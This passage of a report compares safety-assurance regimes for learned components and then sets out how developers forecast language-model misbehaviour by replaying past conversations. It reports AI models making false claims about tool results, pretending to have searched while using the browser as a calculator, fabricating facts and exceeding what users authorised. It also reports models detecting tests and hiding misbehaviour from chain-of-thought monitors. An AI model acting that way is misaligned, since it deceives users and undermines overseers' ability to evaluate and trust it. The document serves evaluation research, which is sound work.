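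As adopted in 2024, the Act applies Article 10 directly to many medical devices but not to aircraft or road vehicles, which have their own safety laws. In aviation, the Act works through its Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law (EASA, 2026). EASA states in its summary of the November proposal that the proposal responds to the Act's high-risk requirements.

Article 10 does not yet apply. Its duties were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

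The next table compares the regimes as they stood in early October 2026.

| Rule or standard | What it asks of the evidence | What it leaves to judgement | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Complete, representative and traceable data, with separate test data | The target distribution and the "necessary level" of coverage | No, unless EASA refers to it in a project |
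| NPA 2025-07 | Data that represent the operating conditions | Largely the same | No, it is still a proposal |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Estimates of known and unknown risk, and a managed dataset | The acceptable risk and the amount of validation | No |
| UL 4600 | A complete safety case with independent assessment | Which evidence is enough | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | An audit and tests of the vehicle | Which further scenarios to test | Yes, where countries apply it |
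| FDA | Independent test data that represent the patients | Sample size and acceptable error rate | The need for authorisation does, but the guidance does not |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Relevant, representative and complete data | What is sufficient for the purpose | Yes, but its duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Can assurance of the data carry the claim?

These rules reflect a disagreement about which evidence should matter most. One side holds that good data, a sound training process and an independent test set can support a safety claim. In aviation, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues make this case most fully in a joint EASA and Daedalean report, where they argue for statistical guarantees on unseen inputs that follow the right distribution. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at DLR supply practical checks for the same approach. Article 10 and ISO/PAS 8800 share much of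 its reasoning, although neither treats data as sufficient for safety.

The best argument for this view is that the component's behaviour comes from data, so engineers should look there for the cause of its errors. For modest requirements like those of the invented detector, a random test set is also feasible, and it covers even the conditions that nobody listed.

The view depends on knowing how often each condition occurs in operation, or on being able to sample from operation at random. EASA acknowledges that reliable knowledge of those distributions is hard to obtain. The agency builds its guidance around learning assurance but does not rely on it completely. The concept paper has a separate part on mitigating the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or verify a model.

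### Protection that does not depend on the network

Other engineers would rely little on the learned component and build safety from parts they can verify by conventional means. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design in which a complex controller runs the system while it behaves well, and a simple, thoroughly verified one takes over before the system leaves a safe state. The ASTM International standard F3269 applies a similar design to aircraft, to bound the behaviour of complex functions at run time. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, is more restrictive and recommends against AI-based fault correction at all but the lowest of its four safety levels.

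The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks from such uses, because nobody can trace their behaviour to written requirements in the ordinary way.

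An independent backup can make strict claims much easier to test. Suppose an airline will accept at most one approach in a million in which the invented detector misses the runway and the backup fails to catch the error. The detector misses 6 runways in 10,000, so the backup may fail on at most 1 in 600 of those misses. Testing the two together would take about 3 million approaches without a failure. Engineers can instead test the backup with the detector switched off, which is equivalent to a miss. By the zero-failure formula, about 1,800 such trials without a failure are enough.

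Those 1,800 trials have to match the conditions in which the detector misses. About a third of its misses happen in fog at night on a wet runway, so the trials need about 600 approaches of that kind. A random choice of 1,800 approaches would include about two. To plan the trials correctly, engineers must already know from the reference dataset where the detector fails. They therefore still need operating data, although the architecture reduces how much they have to demonstrate with it.

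A simple backup is also hard to find for perception, because no simple program can check whether an image contains a runway the way one can check whether an aircraft is flying too slowly. The monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed about half of the network's errors. Pilots are not an automatic solution either. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

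Some rules give credit for independent checks. For AI tools that approved organisations use in their work, EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This approach works well for an AI tool that drafts a maintenance plan, because an engineer can read the plan before anyone acts on it. It is less useful for a runway detector, because pilots may have only seconds to check its output.

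### Does only operating experience settle it?

Another group gives most weight to what happens in service. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that only a long period of operation after a software fix can rule out that the fix made matters worse. Waymo uses the same kind of evidence when it compares its crashes with those of human drivers. The United States Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) favours an incremental approach that builds experience with lower-risk uses first.

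Operating experience includes what the developer's description of operation left out, such as other drivers' reactions and the queues of requests that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. But it comes late and applies to the version that was running when it was collected.

ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, shows how demanding a formal version can be. It lets a manufacturer use a "proven in use" argument in place of some development evidence. For its highest safety level, the argument calls for about 1.2 billion hours of service without a relevant incident. This number follows from the zero-failure formula for a rate of one in a billion hours at 70% confidence:

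n = ln(1/0.3) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ hours

A million cars, each driving 400 hours a year, would take three years to accumulate 1.2 billion hours. Ordinary car parts can stay unchanged for that long, but a driving network that the developer retrains every few months would not. The manufacturer would have to show that the earlier evidence remains valid after each change, and nobody has a good way to show that for new weights.

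Under UL 4600, the developer can support the safety case with all three kinds of evidence (test data, independent protection and results from service). The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators to check the safety case's claims during operation. For the invented detector, one claim might be that at most 0.1% of approaches take place in fog at night on a wet runway. If flight records show 0.3%, the claim is false, and the developer has to revise the safety case even if no accident has occurred. This is a better use of operating data than waiting for accidents, because the data usually show that an assumption is wrong long before it leads to an accident.

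EASA also combines learning assurance for the data, a limit on criticality, and recordings from service to check performance. It plans to revisit the limit once the industry has gained experience with machine learning. Approvals at level C will supply some of that experience, but slowly. Even 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need ten years to collect the 30 million failure-free hours that a level B claim requires, and the component would have to stay unchanged throughout.

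## Validating general-purpose AI models against past use

The developer of a runway detector can try to write down its operational design domain (ODD), but nobody can do this for a general-purpose language model, a neural network that writes text in reply to whatever people type. Its users decide what it is for, and they may ask it to plan a meal, check a contract or explain a blood test. A developer could describe each conversation by its language, length and subject, but could not set limits on these parameters or list them all. Agents are language models that also act through tools, for example by editing files or running programs. Their domain is even wider because it includes the state of every system they can reach.

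The correct output is also hard to define, because one question can have thousands of acceptable answers. Developers therefore count specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a fact, and usually use another model, called a grader, to count them.

Without an operational design domain (ODD), there is no defined set of conditions against which to calculate a coverage score. A random sample of real use doesn't need an ODD, and companies that run chatbots have plenty of conversations to sample. But people had those conversations with an earlier model, so the sample may not represent how they will use the new one.

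### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described a way to use these records in December 2025 under the name "production evaluations". Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, develop it into a procedure with five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
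2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, add them to the list, and fix the grader's instructions.
4. Use the share of replies that the grader flags as the forecast for each kind.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

If X is the new model and Y the old one, the forecast for misbehaviour c is r_c(X → Y), the share of X's replies in Y's conversations that are flagged for c. This estimates r_c(X), the share flagged once people use X. The fifth step is the most valuable because it shows how wrong the forecast was.

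Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed account identifiers and identifiable information. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, staff and Enterprise accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and the coding agent Codex. They acknowledge that the results mainly represent the conversations that were left. People may well use temporary chats, or refuse to share data, for their most sensitive conversations, where a bad answer could do the most harm.

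### Forecasts and outcomes for GPT-5.4

The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table gives the rates for seven of them, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The last column is calculated from the previous two columns.

| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
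| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| False claims about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something.

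The simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 over all its forecasts for this series of models. That measure counts overestimates and underestimates equally, but only overestimates are acceptable in a safety case. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, including every one that was wrong by more than a factor of two.

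A much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, did about as well as the simulation. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior but was no better on average (p = 0.66). Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation scored better for 8 of these. Developers most want to know about these larger changes, but nobody can tell beforehand which kinds will change that much.

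Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. Across three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes, while the usual tests predicted 7. The simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's rates more accurately (p = 0.047), but the team does not count this as confirmation because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. It had also revised the forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results.

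To find the source of the errors, OpenAI reran GPT-5.4 on conversations it had already had with users. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the test set-up or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the set-up. If the set-up had matched real operation perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI suspects the main fault was a difference in the software that generated the replies, and has since fixed it.

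Comparing the forecast with the outcome cannot reveal the grader's false positives. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 incidents per 100,000, more than twice the observed rate for extremism. Both figures would be too high by the same amount, so they would still agree.

Like any random sample, a simulation based on past conversations is likely to miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The team's audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000. There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where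 the behaviour first appeared, but this is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### When people use the new model differently

The GPT-5 tests covered successive versions of one product, released one to three months apart, so users had little time to change their habits. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about a model with substantially new abilities. If 1% of traffic moved to a new use, this could add up to 1,000 incidents per 100,000 replies under the total variation bound, three times the highest rate in the table.

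An experiment with WildChat gives some idea of the effect of using old conversations. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Replaying 100,000 of them with recent models gave an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, and outside evaluators can use WildChat without seeing anyone's private messages.

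The old conversations were less useful for predicting behaviour in newer kinds of work. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as false claims about tools. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the post, which gives an average error factor of 3.6 for a group of eight kinds that includes these six. Larger errors for agents are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, while agents often work through hundreds of steps.

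Using the most recent conversations should reduce the mismatch, but those conversations cannot include tasks that people will try only after a model can do them. To cover those tasks, the developer needs a limited release and a new sample of conversations from it.

### Recorded conversations and simulated tools

A runway in a recorded approach looks the same whatever the detector reports, but a conversation depends on what the model wrote earlier. If the old model gave a wrong answer and the user corrected it, the new model continues from a mistake it might never have made, and nobody replies to the mistakes it does make. Williams and colleagues simulate only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more, but one reply cannot show a user coming to rely on a model over weeks.

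The problem is worse for agents, because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and the recording then contains no result for it. Running the command on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the result. To make the simulation realistic, it gives that model the original recording, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and results, and read-only access to network services.

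To test how realistic the simulations were, the team showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help, and 49.5% when it had all of it. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time. Like other two-sample tests, the test can miss errors in rare situations. The original recording helps least when the new model does something very different from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a reliable result.

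### Models that recognise a test

A language model can often detect that it is being tested, and may behave better as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and commonly measure it by searching the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) for remarks about being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Such a rise could make a later version look safer than an earlier one even if both would behave the same in use.

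Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one set of experiments, adding or removing remarks about testing changed how often models acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of openly available models. Counting remarks may miss awareness that a model doesn't express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for each of the six models studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal values to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. This shows that the models represent some difference between the prompts, but not that they act on it.

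Replayed conversations should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and this was true for GPT-5.2. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to sort transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests, largely because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

Results for a newer model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, using Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original recordings. OpenAI gives these figures less weight because several models produced the recordings, and prefers the judging test, in which Astra's simulated sessions passed as real 42.6% of the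 time. But the mix of models in the recordings does not explain the gap between Astra and Sol, because both were run on the same tasks. Astra may detect the simulation more often, or its reasoning may show the same suspicion during real work. OpenAI could check by measuring evaluation awareness in Astra's real sessions.

Outside testers had the same difficulty. Apollo found remarks about being tested in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could not determine how much Astra's frequent suspicion that its surroundings were simulated had affected its behaviour. Developers other than OpenAI also face this problem. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 expresses evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier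 Claude models.

### What developers claim and who checks it

Developers publish their safety evidence in system cards, which are reports released with a new model. In the card for Astra, OpenAI claims that Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than Sol on the replayed coding tasks (34 against 73). In most cases of misbehaviour, the model went further than its user had authorised. The reduction is 57% if tasks in which either model mentioned being tested are left out. The difference between the models is too large to be due to chance.

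Neither model received a flag at the highest level of severity. By the zero-failure formula, 54,218 tasks without such a flag put the rate of highest-severity failures below about 1 in 18,000, if the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing. The second condition is doubtful because the monitor relies on the chain of thought and, according to the same card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore come from failures that have become harder to detect. OpenAI presents the replay as an additional signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for the public, who use the model differently.

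Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also argues by comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. It states that Anthropic judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. Anthropic also monitors its models' behavior in internal use, and a system card from May 2026 includes a test of evaluation awareness based on transcripts of that use.

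A comparison can show that a model has improved, but certification usually requires it to meet a limit. Aviation rules limit the rate of dangerous failures, but no developer has proposed an acceptable rate for fabricated facts. Such a rate would be hard to set because a false date in a quiz and a false drug dose count as the same kind of failure.

Proposed safety cases for advanced AI commonly rest on the claim that a model is incapable of serious harm, that other safeguards would contain it, or that it can be trusted not to cause harm. Replayed conversations mainly support the last claim, and only for failures common enough to appear in the sample.

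No authority in the United States or the European Union certifies a general-purpose model before release as aviation authorities certify aircraft. The EU AI Act's data article applies to high-risk systems, and the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models include testing but not prior approval. Apollo and AISI can report what they find, but the developer decides whether to release the model and how much access testers get, and Apollo had only three days with Astra. An authority could improve on this by requiring developers to register forecasts before release and having an independent body compare those forecasts with real use. It would not need to define an ODD first.
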